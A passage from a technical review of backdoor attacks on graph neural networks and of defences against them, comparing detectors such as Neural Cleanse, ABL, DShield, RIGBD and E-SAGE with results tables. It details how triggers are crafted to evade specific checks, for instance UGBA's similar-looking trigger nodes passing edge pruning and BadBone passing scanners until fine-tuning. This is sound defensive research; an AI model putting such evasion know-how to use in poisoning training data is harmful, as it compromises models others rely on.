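Zhang, Ma and Dai tested the effect of label scarcity more directly by hiding a random part of the training labels. BA-Logic's success rate fell somewhat, and clean accuracy fell more. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fewer labels always help an attacker, because the success rate had almost no room to rise and having fewer labels also made the attacker's own model worse at choosing nodes to poison. A better test would keep the same poisoned nodes and remove only clean labels.

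BA-Logic's results are also poor evidence of how few nodes an attacker needs. The experimenters withheld half of the Cora graph, then poisoned 100 labelled nodes of one class in the rest. An average class has only about 193 nodes there, so the attacker placed triggers on roughly half of a class of that size.

An attacker can also use unlabelled nodes, because their features enter the averages too. In Dai and colleagues' split of Cora, about 1,900 unlabelled training nodes could influence the model in this way. A platform that checks every label would still need to check the features of the nodes around the labelled ones.

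### Graphs that outsiders can edit

Fake accounts and dummy papers are easy to create, and it is often easy to link them to other people's nodes. For instance, a tiny payment adds a link to somebody else's account without changing that person's record. Developers of image models also collect data from the internet, but adding a photograph doesn't change the others.

How much a new link helps an attacker depends on its direction. Experiments on Cora usually treat a citation as a two-way link, so a paper receives messages from papers that cite it. If a model used only a paper's own references, a dummy paper citing it could not send it messages. A social network could likewise count only links that both users have accepted.

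Molecules and circuits are less open to changes by outsiders. An outsider might contribute a poisoned molecule to a public dataset, but cannot attach atoms to the molecules already there. The third-party supplier in Yu and colleagues' threat model could tamper with any of these graphs, but also with any other kind of data.

### Are image models any safer?

No published experiment seems to compare GNNs and image models fairly. Their poisoning rates are not equivalent, because a poisoned node also affects its neighbours, while a poisoned image is a separate example. Their triggers also differ in size. *BadNets* needed only a single pixel, while the first attack on whole graphs rewired a number of nodes equal to a fifth of the average graph's size. This gives little reason to think image models are difficult to backdoor, although the *BadNets* attacker also controlled the training.

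A fairer test would train an image network on a set of pictures and a GNN on the same pictures converted to graphs, with equally strong triggers and the same number of poisoned examples. Khan and colleagues used graphs made from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but all four of their models were GNNs. Zhang, Ma and Dai adapted two attacks on video models to whole graphs, and one version reached 95.2% on NCI1, against 94.4% for BA-Logic. This shows that attack methods can transfer between fields, but not which kind of model is easier to attack.

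In the closest available comparison, Gosch and colleagues tested GNNs against an ordinary neural network, which ignores links, on the same nodes. They used the two largest classes of a citation graph and of a graph of Wikipedia articles, with ten labelled nodes per class. When the attacker could slightly alter the features of every labelled node, all the GNNs kept more provably correct predictions than the ordinary network. Most GNNs also did better in a backdoor test where the attacker altered unlabelled training nodes and the test node, even though the ordinary network never trained on the altered nodes.

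These results cover only small feature changes, where averaging over clean neighbours helps. Most attacks on single nodes instead add new nodes or links. An attached trigger cannot affect a network that ignores links, so GNNs are more exposed than an ordinary network to attackers who can add neighbours. They may be less exposed to attackers who can only edit the victim's own features.

The apparent weakness of GNNs may also come partly from a late start on defence. In 2022, five years after *BadNets*, *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* still described backdoor defence for GNNs as unexplored, although researchers had already studied backdoor defence for image models extensively.

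## Why has defence lagged, and do image-model defences work on graphs?

Researchers had been publishing backdoor attacks on GNNs for more than two years before a defence designed for GNNs appeared. Defenders could use methods developed for image models in the meantime, but these have mostly done badly on graphs. Each method relies on detecting a side effect that backdoors in image models tend to have. Graph backdoors often lack that side effect, or message passing produces something similar in clean nodes.

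### From image attacks to graph defences

Gu and colleagues released *BadNets* in 2017. Another paper from that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by supplying data, without running the training. Defences soon followed, with fine-pruning and activation clustering in 2018, Neural Cleanse in 2019 and anti-backdoor learning (ABL) in 2021.

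The random-subgraph attack and GTA both came out as preprints in June 2020. Xi and colleagues, who presented GTA at a security conference in August 2021, also call it the first backdoor attack on GNNs. The earliest defence in the survey by Yang and colleagues is *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, from September 2022.

That survey, first posted in June 2024, lists 23 attacks and three defences:

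| Year | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 12 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 |

The years are approximate, because the survey dates some papers by their preprint and others by their publication, and the last row is probably incomplete. The survey misses some defences. It counts the paper by Dai and colleagues only as an attack, although Yu and colleagues credit it with a defence, edge pruning, and it leaves out XGBD, a detector from 2023 that uses explanation tools. Counting these two, attacks still outnumber defences by more than four to one. All three defences in the survey protect models that label whole graphs, while 11 of the attacks can target single nodes.

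More defences have appeared since then, including DShield, GraphProt and *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* in 2025, and PRAETORIAN and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* in 2026. But new attacks such as BadGCL and BadImplant have also appeared, so the gap may not have closed.

Attacks are probably easier to publish, which would explain much of the imbalance. An attack paper has to show that one method works in one setting, and graph learning has many settings. According to the survey, what was new in five of the 23 attacks was that they extended an earlier kind of backdoor to another setting or task, such as federated learning or link prediction. A defence has to work against many attacks at once and keep clean accuracy high. Yu and colleagues, for example, tested DShield against 21 attacks, on seven datasets and two kinds of GNN.

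### Common tests

Image researchers can compare methods on shared benchmarks. BackdoorBench, released in 2022, runs many attacks and defences with the same code, datasets and poisoning rates. For TrojAI, a US government research programme, NIST has tested how well detectors distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The closest equivalent for graphs in the survey is Bkd-FedGNN (2023), which covers only federated training. It varies factors such as the trigger's size and position and the number of malicious clients.

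Papers on GNNs do share datasets, but they set up the attacks differently. The table shows success rates against undefended models in the tests of DShield by Yu and colleagues and in the tests of PRAETORIAN, which Yang and colleagues introduced in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*:

| Attack and dataset | DShield tests | PRAETORIAN tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph, Pubmed | 62.8% (40 poisoned nodes) | 28.6% (40) |
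| Random subgraph, OGB-arxiv | 84.8% (160) | 47.3% (565) |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 52.1% (160) | 93.7% (565) |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 19.9% (80) | 91.7% (160) |

The DPGBA triggers had one node in the DShield tests and three in the PRAETORIAN tests, which could account for much of the difference in the last row. On Pubmed, the number of poisoned nodes was the same, but the choice of target class may have mattered. In four of the five DShield tests on Pubmed, models trained without any triggers gave the target label to about 40% of the triggered nodes. A defence's results can therefore be much better or worse depending on whose version of an attack is used to test it.

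### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model. For each class $y$, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images from the other classes to $y$:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\ y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $m$ is a mask that sets how much of each pixel to replace, $\delta$ is the pattern to put there, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. If most classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and one needs only 12, the small patch is probably close to the attacker's trigger.

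This works if a single small patch fools the model on nearly every image. It also needs a definition of "small", which is easy with pixels because they all use the same scale. On a graph, the defender has to decide how many feature changes equal one new link. The defender must also find a place for the trigger in every graph, whereas the mask stays in the same position on every image. In a molecule of 19 atoms, a three-node trigger can replace existing nodes in up to $19 \times 18 \times 17 = 5{,}814$ ways.

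Xi and colleagues adapted the search to graphs to see whether it would catch GTA. They measured the cost of a trigger $g_t$ by how much it differs from the subgraph $g$ it replaces. This cost, $\Delta(g_t, g)$, adds up the absolute differences between the nodes' features and counts their links among the features. For each class $y$, the defender looks for

$$\min_{g_t}\ \sum_{G}\ \min_{g \subset G}\ \Delta(g_t, g) \qquad \text{such that} \qquad f(G \ominus g \oplus g_t) = y$$

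where $G$ runs over clean graphs from other classes and $G \ominus g \oplus g_t$ is the graph with $g$ replaced by the trigger.

Xi and colleagues ran the test on the public pre-trained model from their attack experiments, with 100 molecules from each of the two Toxicant classes. Two classes are too few to find an outlier, so they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far two distributions differ, to compare the amount of change needed to move molecules into each class. They tested the hypothesis that the attacker's class needs less change. A small p-value counts against this hypothesis and makes the model look clean.

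| What the defender's search could vary between graphs | Clean model | Complete subgraph | Optimised fixed trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Features | $5.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Features and links | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The models with fixed triggers look suspicious in every row, while the GTA model looks much like a clean one. Xi and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse relies on one shortcut that works for all inputs, whereas GTA can give each graph its own.

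Their explanation fits the first row, but in the last row the defender's search could also fit a trigger to each graph, and GTA still escaped detection. A search with that much freedom probably finds small changes that would fool any model, as adversarial examples do. The changes needed did get smaller on every model when the search had more freedom, and even the fixed triggers became harder to detect.

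The test uses the attacker's class in its hypothesis, but a real defender does not know which class that is. The tiny p-values for the clean model suggest that the other class was easier to reach, so a defender who checked that class could have raised a false alarm. A large p-value also means only that the test failed to rule out a backdoor, which is weaker than evidence for one. Still, the contrast between GTA and the fixed triggers is large and in the expected direction.

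### Anti-backdoor learning

ABL works during training and needs no clean data, so it suits a defender who has only a suspicious dataset. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it took only about a second on Cora. It relies on the observation that image models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because a trigger is a simpler clue than the object in the picture.

Suppose that, early in training, the model gives a poisoned image's label a probability of 0.9 and a clean image's label a probability of 0.3. The losses are $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ and $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$. ABL sets aside the examples with the lowest losses, $D_b$, and then trains the model to get them wrong while it learns the remaining examples, $D_c$:

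$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{i \in D_b} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Yu and colleagues tested ABL against nine attacks on single nodes, on four graphs. The table gives the success rates of five of these attacks with a GCN, first without a defence and then with ABL:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
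| Random subgraph | 53.1% → 54.9% | 62.8% → 65.2% | 98.9% → 40.4% | 84.8% → 84.7% |
| GTA | 96.2% → 97.8% | 96.5% → 100.0% | 95.2% → 95.9% | 52.1% → 49.6% |
| UGBA | 97.5% → 97.4% | 93.3% → 91.5% | 94.8% → 95.9% | 99.4% → 98.8% |
| GCBA | 81.7% → 79.7% | 78.9% → 83.4% | 60.5% → 66.9% | 26.8% → 2.7% |
| PerCBA | 84.9% → 88.7% | 100.0% → 82.5% | 7.1% → 1.4% | 18.1% → 22.0% |

ABL lowered the attack success rate by ten percentage points or more in only three of 36 cases across all nine attacks. The rate went up in 22 cases, usually by less than five points. Clean accuracy fell by about two points at most.

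The largest drop in attack success, by far, was for the random subgraph on Flickr. The GCN classifies only about half of the clean Flickr nodes correctly, so it presumably learns many of them slowly, and a crude trigger might stand out against them. This cannot be the full explanation, because the success rates of GTA and UGBA did not drop on the same graph. The random subgraph's remaining success rate of 40.4% is still high, given that in tests with other attacks on Flickr, models trained without triggers gave the target label to fewer than 5% of the triggered nodes.

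ABL's results with a GAT were erratic. It lowered the attack success rate by at least ten points in nine of 36 cases and raised it by at least ten in four. GTA's success rate on Pubmed rose from 40.0% to 91.2%. On OGB-arxiv, ABL cut UGBA's success rate from 50.7% to 2.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points. The largest drop, from 100.0% to 5.4%, was for PerCBA on Pubmed. The next largest, from 99.3% to 10.8% for UGBA on Cora, may be a misprint, because the same figure with the same margin of error appears in the table for edge pruning against the random subgraph.

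Yu and colleagues suggest that the pattern seen in images may not hold on graphs because edges connect the examples. Averaging over neighbours could explain this. If a node has four neighbours of its own class, averaging the five nodes cuts the variance of their random differences to a fifth. Clean nodes of the same class then look more alike, so the model can learn them quickly too. A single trigger node attached to such a node makes up only a sixth of its average. Both effects shrink the difference in learning speed that ABL depends on.

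The small number of labels may also matter. ABL normally sets aside 1% of the training examples, which is 500 pictures in a dataset of 50,000. Cora has a few hundred labelled nodes, so 1% would be only a handful, fewer than the ten poisoned ones. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to record which nodes ABL sets aside and how many are poisoned.

### Activation clustering

In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspicious data, collects its hidden representations of examples with the same label, and splits them into two groups. A stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign may both have the label "speed limit", but the network uses different evidence for each, so their representations should differ. If one group is unusually small or far from the other, the defender checks or removes it.

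Yu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whether activation clustering would work on graphs. They plotted the hidden representations of Cora nodes after several attacks, including GTA and UGBA. The poisoned nodes formed a group, as activation clustering requires, but the group lay close to the genuine nodes of the target class. A clustering algorithm might still separate the two. The plots can't show whether it would, because they were made with t-SNE, which distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two.

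A model trained without labels on the same graphs placed the poisoned nodes far from the target class. This suggests that the labels pull the two groups together during ordinary training, which is why DShield compares models trained with and without labels.

Message passing can also blur the boundary between the groups. In the earlier Cora example, the untouched neighbour $a$ ended at $(1, 0.125)$, halfway between the poisoned paper $v$ at $(1, 0.25)$ and a paper with no trigger nearby at $(1, 0)$. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned node's neighbours often share its label, so the nodes the defender is trying to split would include ones like $a$.

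Clustering also works better with many examples. In Dai and colleagues' split of Cora, an average class has between 31 and 39 labelled nodes, so even with ten poisoned nodes added, the defender has fewer than 50 points to divide, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. An algorithm set to find two groups will also divide a clean class, for example because its papers cover two topics, and with so few points it is hard to tell a natural division from one caused by an attack.

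### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning is meant to repair a backdoored model without finding the poisoned examples. The defender runs clean data through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, and trains the rest a little longer on clean data. This should work if the backdoor uses neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs.

Pruning would work perfectly in the Cora example. The second number in each representation records the rare word, so removing it reduces the score for "theory" to 0 and ends the attack. Ordinary papers are unaffected because their second number is already 0. A DPGBA trigger would be harder to remove, because it resembles ordinary data and so probably activates neurons that the model needs for clean nodes. GNNs also tend to have fewer neurons to spare. Kipf and Welling's GCN for Cora has 16 hidden units, while large image networks have thousands.

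Clean data is also harder to get. A checked image is clean regardless of the rest of the dataset, but a node is clean only if no trigger lies within reach of message passing. If the defender used the neighbour $a$ as a clean example, its value of 0.125 would make the backdoor neuron look active. The defender in Yu and colleagues' threat model has no verified nodes, which rules out fine-pruning in its usual form.

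Pruning would have no planted neurons to remove against GFM-BA, because the attacker does not change the encoder's weights. It might still disrupt the attack by changing the encoder, but it could also disrupt the model's normal predictions.

### Are whole graphs more like images?

Yu and colleagues state that image defences protect against backdoors in graph classification, and they concentrate on node classification. Their claim makes some sense because each graph is a separate training example with its own loss and representation, so ABL and activation clustering could run on whole graphs with few changes.

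However, Yu and colleagues do not test the claim. Their experiments on whole graphs use three datasets and compare DShield only with no defence. One dataset is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, converted into graphs of about 75 nodes each. They could have used it to run the same image defence on the pictures and on the graphs.

Xi and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on whole molecules and it missed GTA, which is direct evidence against the claim. We can infer little from this about ABL or activation clustering, because neither searches for a trigger. Both may well do better on whole graphs than on single nodes, but the only argument for this so far is that classifying whole graphs looks similar to classifying images.

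### Why the methods transfer badly

Yang and colleagues, who designed PRAETORIAN, point out that a person can often see when an image has the wrong label. Nobody can tell the class of a Pubmed paper by looking at its links and a list of 500 numbers. This makes a graph dataset harder to clean by hand, but it does not explain why Neural Cleanse or ABL should fail, because neither depends on a person inspecting the images. Clean-label attacks on images would pass visual inspection too.

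Their argument about triggers is more convincing. A graph trigger can be dense or sparse, have any number of nodes and sit anywhere in the graph, so a defence that looks for one pattern will miss others. Triggers from a single attack can also differ between datasets. When Yang and colleagues ran DPGBA with three-node triggers, it learnt to attach each trigger to its victim by one edge on Cora and by three on OGB-arxiv.

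This variety helps explain the result for Neural Cleanse, which has to reconstruct the trigger. It cannot be the main problem for ABL, which does not use the trigger's shape. Yang and colleagues also cite message passing, which seems a better explanation for ABL's failures. They argue these points without testing them. Their main comparison includes four other defences, but not Neural Cleanse, ABL, activation clustering or fine-pruning.

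One part of ABL does seem to carry over to graphs. After identifying suspicious nodes, both DShield and PRAETORIAN train the final model to do badly on them, much as ABL does with the examples it sets aside. The main difficulty on graphs may therefore be finding the poisoned examples.

### Image defences also fail on images

Backdoors can evade these defences even on image models. BadBone, a 2026 attack described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, targets large pre-trained image models. Its backdoor works only if the user has adapted the model by prompt learning and the input contains the trigger. Before prompt learning, the trigger worked on a poisoned model 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as on a clean model. Afterwards, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

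BadBone tested six published defences against its models. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six poisoned models as clean. A third detector, MNTD, detected the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. CLP, which prunes suspicious parts of a network, suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse was unlikely to detect the backdoor in this test, because the scan ran before the trigger had any effect. Scanning the adapted model would be a fairer test, but many users would check a model when they download it, and the attack exploits that habit. Help Net Security also reports that the attacker needs only a rough substitute for the victim's data. In one case, the trigger still worked with a poor substitute, but the adapted model became almost useless at its real task, which the victim would notice.

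The attack has been demonstrated only in the laboratory, with no known use against deployed systems. It also requires the victim to use the label mapping that the model's provider recommends. Users of graph prompts face a related risk from CrossBA, but that attack should be easier to detect before adaptation because the downloaded encoder already groups triggered graphs together.

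## How do the defences designed for graphs work?

Most defences designed for graphs try to find the poisoned examples in a suspicious training graph, and they differ mainly in what they look for. Some look for unusual features or links, and others look for a trigger's effect on a model's predictions. Each method assumes something about triggers, so an attack that violates the assumption can evade the method.

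### Dissimilar links and unusual nodes

Edge pruning, which later papers call Prune, deletes the links between nodes with the lowest cosine similarity. It relies on genuine links joining similar nodes and the attacker's links joining dissimilar ones. Dai and colleagues introduced the method and designed the UGBA attack to evade it.

Suppose a paper $v$ contains four words from the vocabulary, and so does every node linked to it. With features of 0 and 1, the cosine similarity is then the number of shared words divided by four:

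| Node linked to $v$ | Words shared with $v$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine paper $a$ | 2 | 0.50 |
| Genuine paper $b$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Trigger node with random words | 0 | 0.00 |
| UGBA-style trigger node, with three of $v$'s words and one rare word | 3 | 0.75 |

Deleting links with a similarity below 0.2 cuts off the random trigger node but not the UGBA-style one. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the defender would cut off both genuine papers before reaching the UGBA-style node.

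Real triggers show a similar pattern. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* compares each node's features with the combined features of its neighbours. On Cora, the average cosine similarity was 0.18 for clean nodes, 0.16 for UGBA's trigger nodes and −0.12 for GTA's. Genuine Cora features are never negative, so GTA's negative average is possible only if its trigger nodes contain negative values, and checking for those values is a simpler way to detect them.

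Dai and colleagues also tried a stricter version that discards the labels of the nodes on a deleted link, since one of them may be poisoned. Yu and colleagues tested a defence from the same paper under the name Isolate, which is probably this version. On Cora, it cut the success rate of the random-subgraph attack from 53.1% to 4.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 37.2%. Against GTA, clean accuracy fell much less, to 77.8%, and the attack's success rate was 3.5%.

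Zhang and Dai's outlier removal checks nodes instead of links. Their autoencoder reconstructs the actual feature values, so it can detect scaled-up features that cosine similarity misses. For example, an autoencoder trained on features of 0 and 1 might reconstruct the ordinary node $(1, 0)$ as $(0.9, 0.1)$, with a squared error of 0.02, and the trigger node $(5, 5)$ as $(1, 1)$, with a squared error of 32.

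Deleting the most unusual nodes assumes that trigger nodes are rarer and stranger than genuine ones, but DPGBA uses a discriminator to keep its trigger nodes from standing out. This defence also removes genuine nodes when nobody has attacked the graph. Zhang and Dai deleted 3% of nodes to stop GTA and UGBA, and doing the same to a clean Cora training graph of 2,166 papers would remove 65 genuine ones.

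### Predictions that a small subgraph explains

Because a small trigger can determine a prediction almost alone, several defences search for it with explanation tools such as GNNExplainer. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* was the first of these. It separates poisoned graphs from clean ones using fidelity and infidelity, two measures of how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, and then treats the most important subgraph as the likely trigger. It needs extra validation data to set the threshold between poisoned and clean graphs.

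Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, removed that requirement. Their method is for models that label whole graphs, and it has four steps:

1. The defender trains a GNN on the suspicious dataset.
2. For each training graph, an explanation tool finds the small subgraph that contributes most to the prediction.
3. The defender adds the direct neighbours of this subgraph, in case the tool missed part of the trigger.
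4. They feed the enlarged subgraph back into the model. If the loss on the graph's label is below $10^{-5}$, which means a probability of at least 99.999%, they flag the graph as poisoned.

A clean molecule should fail this test because its label depends on features spread over the molecule, so a small piece is not enough. Yu and colleagues object that GNNs also use small subgraphs to classify normal nodes. The result also depends on the limit set for the subgraph's size. Guan and colleagues allowed four nodes on MUTAG, where the triggers averaged about 3.6 nodes, and six on ENZYMES, a set of protein structures, where they averaged about 6.5. A real defender would not know the trigger size and could easily choose a worse limit.

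To widen the gap between the two groups, they replace the ordinary training loss $\ell$ with a "trap loss":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}} = (\ell - 0.5)^2$$

This holds the loss on most graphs near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. Guan and colleagues expect poisoned graphs to escape the trap because they are easier to learn. But the formula penalises a loss of 0 exactly as much as a loss of 1, so any escape must come from training steps that overshoot. In their test, the trap loss added little.

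XGBD's reported detection accuracy is 92% to 98% against three attacks on three datasets, but only 10% of the graphs were poisoned, so flagging nothing would score 90%. A fairer measure is the AUC, the chance that a random poisoned graph looks more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. XGBD's AUC was between 0.74 and 0.96. In a test of its parts, explanations raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.92, and the two remaining additions raised it to 0.94.

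The same experiments directly show how well ABL, an image defence, works on whole graphs. Its AUC was between 0.67 and 0.87, which is clearly better than guessing but too low for reliable cleaning. When Guan and colleagues set aside the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss after one round of training, only 29% of those graphs were poisoned on AIDS and 38% on ENZYMES. ABL still matched or beat XGBD on AIDS against all three attacks.

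XGBD is also slow with its default explanation tool, taking about 88 seconds per graph on ENZYMES, or nearly 15 hours for all 600 graphs if it processes them one at a time. A faster tool took about one second per graph and did almost as well.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, apply explanations to single nodes, and do so when the model makes a prediction, not during training. The model keeps its backdoor, but the defender tries to cut the trigger off before it takes effect. E-SAGE scores every link near a node by integrated gradients. It gives each link a weight, raises all the weights gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the prediction reacts to each one along the way:

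$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x$ contains the actual inputs and $x'$ is a baseline, usually zero. If the highest-scoring link is above a threshold, E-SAGE deletes it and recomputes all the scores. It has to recompute them because one strong trigger link can make others look unimportant.

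The threshold is higher for nodes with fewer links, because genuine links to these nodes often have high scores too. It is 0.75 for a node with two links and 0.45 for one with ten, so E-SAGE would keep a link scoring 0.6 at the first node and remove it at the second. E-SAGE also removes only one link from a node that has four or fewer. If an attacker attached two triggers to a paper with two genuine links, one trigger would stay attached. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless report that the defence lowered the success rate when UGBA attached two or three triggers to the same node.

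With one trigger per node, E-SAGE lowered UGBA's success rate from 80.1% to 6.1% on Cora, from 93.2% to 6.4% on Pubmed and from 97.6% to 0.1% on Flickr. On clean models, it did not reduce accuracy on Pubmed or Flickr, but accuracy on Cora fell from 82.9% to 77.7%. Cora papers have only about four links each, so losing a genuine link reduces accuracy more there.

Two other papers use explanations to clean the data. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) proposes new explanation-based metrics for detecting backdoored training graphs. *DMGNN* (2024) uses counterfactual explanations, which look for the change to a graph that would switch its label. It aims to find both triggers that stand out from the data and those that blend in, since either kind has to change the label.

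### Predictions that change when links disappear

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fact that a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. Cutting the link between a poisoned node and its trigger should therefore change the prediction sharply, whatever the trigger looks like.

The obvious test is to delete each link in turn. But this is slow on large graphs, and it fails if two links join the trigger to the node, because one always remains. Their defence, RIGBD, deletes links at random instead. It trains a model on the poisoned graph, makes $K$ copies of the graph in which each link disappears with probability $\beta$, and gives each labelled node $i$ the score

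$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\big(p_i,\ p_i^k\big)$$

where $p_i$ contains the predicted probabilities on the full graph and $p_i^k$ those on copy $k$. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the target label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in a model with two classes, the divergence is 1.15. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the divergence is 0.01.

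The main tests used 20 copies and a probability of 0.5, so a trigger with one link disappears in about ten copies. A trigger with two links disappears completely in about five, which is still enough to produce a high score. However, if a node would lose all its links, RIGBD keeps them all. A new account whose only link leads to the trigger therefore keeps that link in every copy.

Deleting links could also disturb clean nodes, partly because a node's own features count for more when it has fewer neighbours. With plain averaging, their share rises from a fifth to a third when a node loses two of its four neighbours. RIGBD therefore leaves each node's own features out of the average during the detection step. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions about the features, deleting links then leaves a clean node's representation after one such layer unchanged on average.

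They also bound how far a single copy can deviate from that average. The bound falls as the number of links grows, but it is too loose to be useful. On Cora, with weights that do not stretch the features and an allowed deviation of 1, it gives no guarantee for a node with fewer than about 22,800 links, and Cora has only 2,708 papers. The support for the method therefore comes from experiments.

To choose a cut-off, RIGBD sorts the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target label. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flags every node above them. This assumes a single target label. If nodes with two different target labels were mixed together near the top, the search could stop after a few nodes.

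Deleting the flagged nodes would not be enough, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues show in one of the few published tests of a trigger on a clean model. On Cora, a model trained without any poison chose the target label 34.7% of the time when given DPGBA's triggers, compared with 97.7% for the poisoned model and 14.3% for random guessing among seven classes. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of DPGBA's success on Cora, but about a third of that success would remain even if the training graph were perfectly cleaned.

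RIGBD therefore keeps the flagged nodes, $V_s$, and trains the final model $f$ to avoid the target label on them:

$$\min_f \ \sum_{i \in V_s} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} \; + \sum_{i \in V_L \setminus V_s} \ell\big(f(v_i), y_i\big)$$

When a node's target-label probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the first sum falls from −0.11 to −2.30. The model thus learns to give the target label a lower probability when the trigger is present.

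RIGBD kept the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA at or below 0.34% on six datasets, with clean accuracy close to that of an undefended model. Much of this protection seems to come from the training step. In a test on OGB-arxiv with only two copies and few deleted links, RIGBD found just 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. Deleting those nodes left DPGBA's success rate at about 80%, but training against them reduced it to 1.9%. The triggers of one attack are probably similar enough for the model to learn the rest from a few.

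### Two models that disagree

DShield, the defence by Yu and colleagues, compares a model trained with the suspicious labels to one trained without them. In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned paper on genetic algorithms may have the label "theory", but its words and links still mostly fit genetic algorithms. Only the model trained with labels therefore places it close to genuine theory papers. Yu and colleagues call this mismatch semantic drift.

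Clean-label attacks cause no such drift, because the poisoned paper really is about theory. For these, DShield looks for attribute over-emphasis, which is excessive weight on a few altered features. Poisoned papers share the same important features, which vary more among the genuine papers in the class.

DShield turns both signs into distances between nodes with the same label:

1. It trains an ordinary model on the poisoned labels and another without labels, by contrastive learning.
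2. For each pair of nodes with the same label, it computes their distance in both models, subtracts the distance with labels from the distance without them, and replaces negative results with zero.
3. It uses gradients to find the features that help each node get its label, compresses them with UMAP, a method for reducing many dimensions to a few, and measures the distances again.
4. It adds the two sets of distances, giving more weight to whichever varies more.
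5. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for one dense group that contains more than half of the nodes with that label. DShield treats this group as normal and the rest as suspicious.

For example, a poisoned node and a genuine theory paper might be 9 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, a difference of 7. Two genuine theory papers might be 3 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, a difference of 1. The poisoned node therefore ends up far from the main group.

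The last step works only if the attacker has poisoned fewer than half of the nodes with the target label. In the usual split of Cora, ten poisoned nodes are well below half. But with 20 genuine labels per class, as in Kipf and Welling's tests, 20 poisoned nodes would make up half. Beyond that point, DShield might treat the poisoned nodes as the normal group.

Every class contains some unusual nodes, so DShield also has to decide which labels the attacker used. It trains another model on the normal nodes and scores each label by how far its suspicious nodes lie from the centre of its normal ones. It then looks for unusual scores by dividing each score's distance from the median by the typical distance. With only two classes, both scores are equally far from the median, so the test cannot identify the attacker's label. This is a serious gap for a fraud detector that only separates fraudulent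 from honest accounts.

The defence returns suspicious nodes with other labels to the training set. It then trains the final model on the normal nodes and, like RIGBD, also trains it to perform badly on the poisoned ones.

Against UGBA on Cora, DShield lowered the success rate from 97.5% to 1.3% and kept a clean accuracy of 82.2%. In its main tests with a GCN, the success rate was below 10% in 32 of 36 combinations of attack and dataset. Two of the exceptions, 35.9% for the random subgraph and 45.8% for TRAP, were on Pubmed. They may not be real failures, because the rate on that graph is about 40% even for clean models. An attack with a single trigger node kept a success rate of 35.7% on OGB-arxiv, which is harder to explain this way because that graph has 40 classes.

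The defence needed both signs. When Yu and colleagues left out UMAP on Cora, the success rate of the clean-label attack GCBA rose back to 74.5%, while UGBA's stayed at 0.1%. When they trained the label-free model without its feature-reconstruction loss on Pubmed, UGBA's success rate rose back to 63.0%, while GCBA's stayed at 1.1%.

### Triggers with too much influence

PRAETORIAN, by Yang and colleagues, relies on the fact that a trigger must outweigh the genuine evidence about a node. An attacker can spread the necessary influence over several trigger nodes that work together or concentrate it in a few powerful ones, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

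The internal-correlation score detects trigger nodes that form a pattern. The defender hides a node's features, uses an autoencoder to rebuild them from its surroundings, and takes the inverse of the error:

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\big)^3}$$

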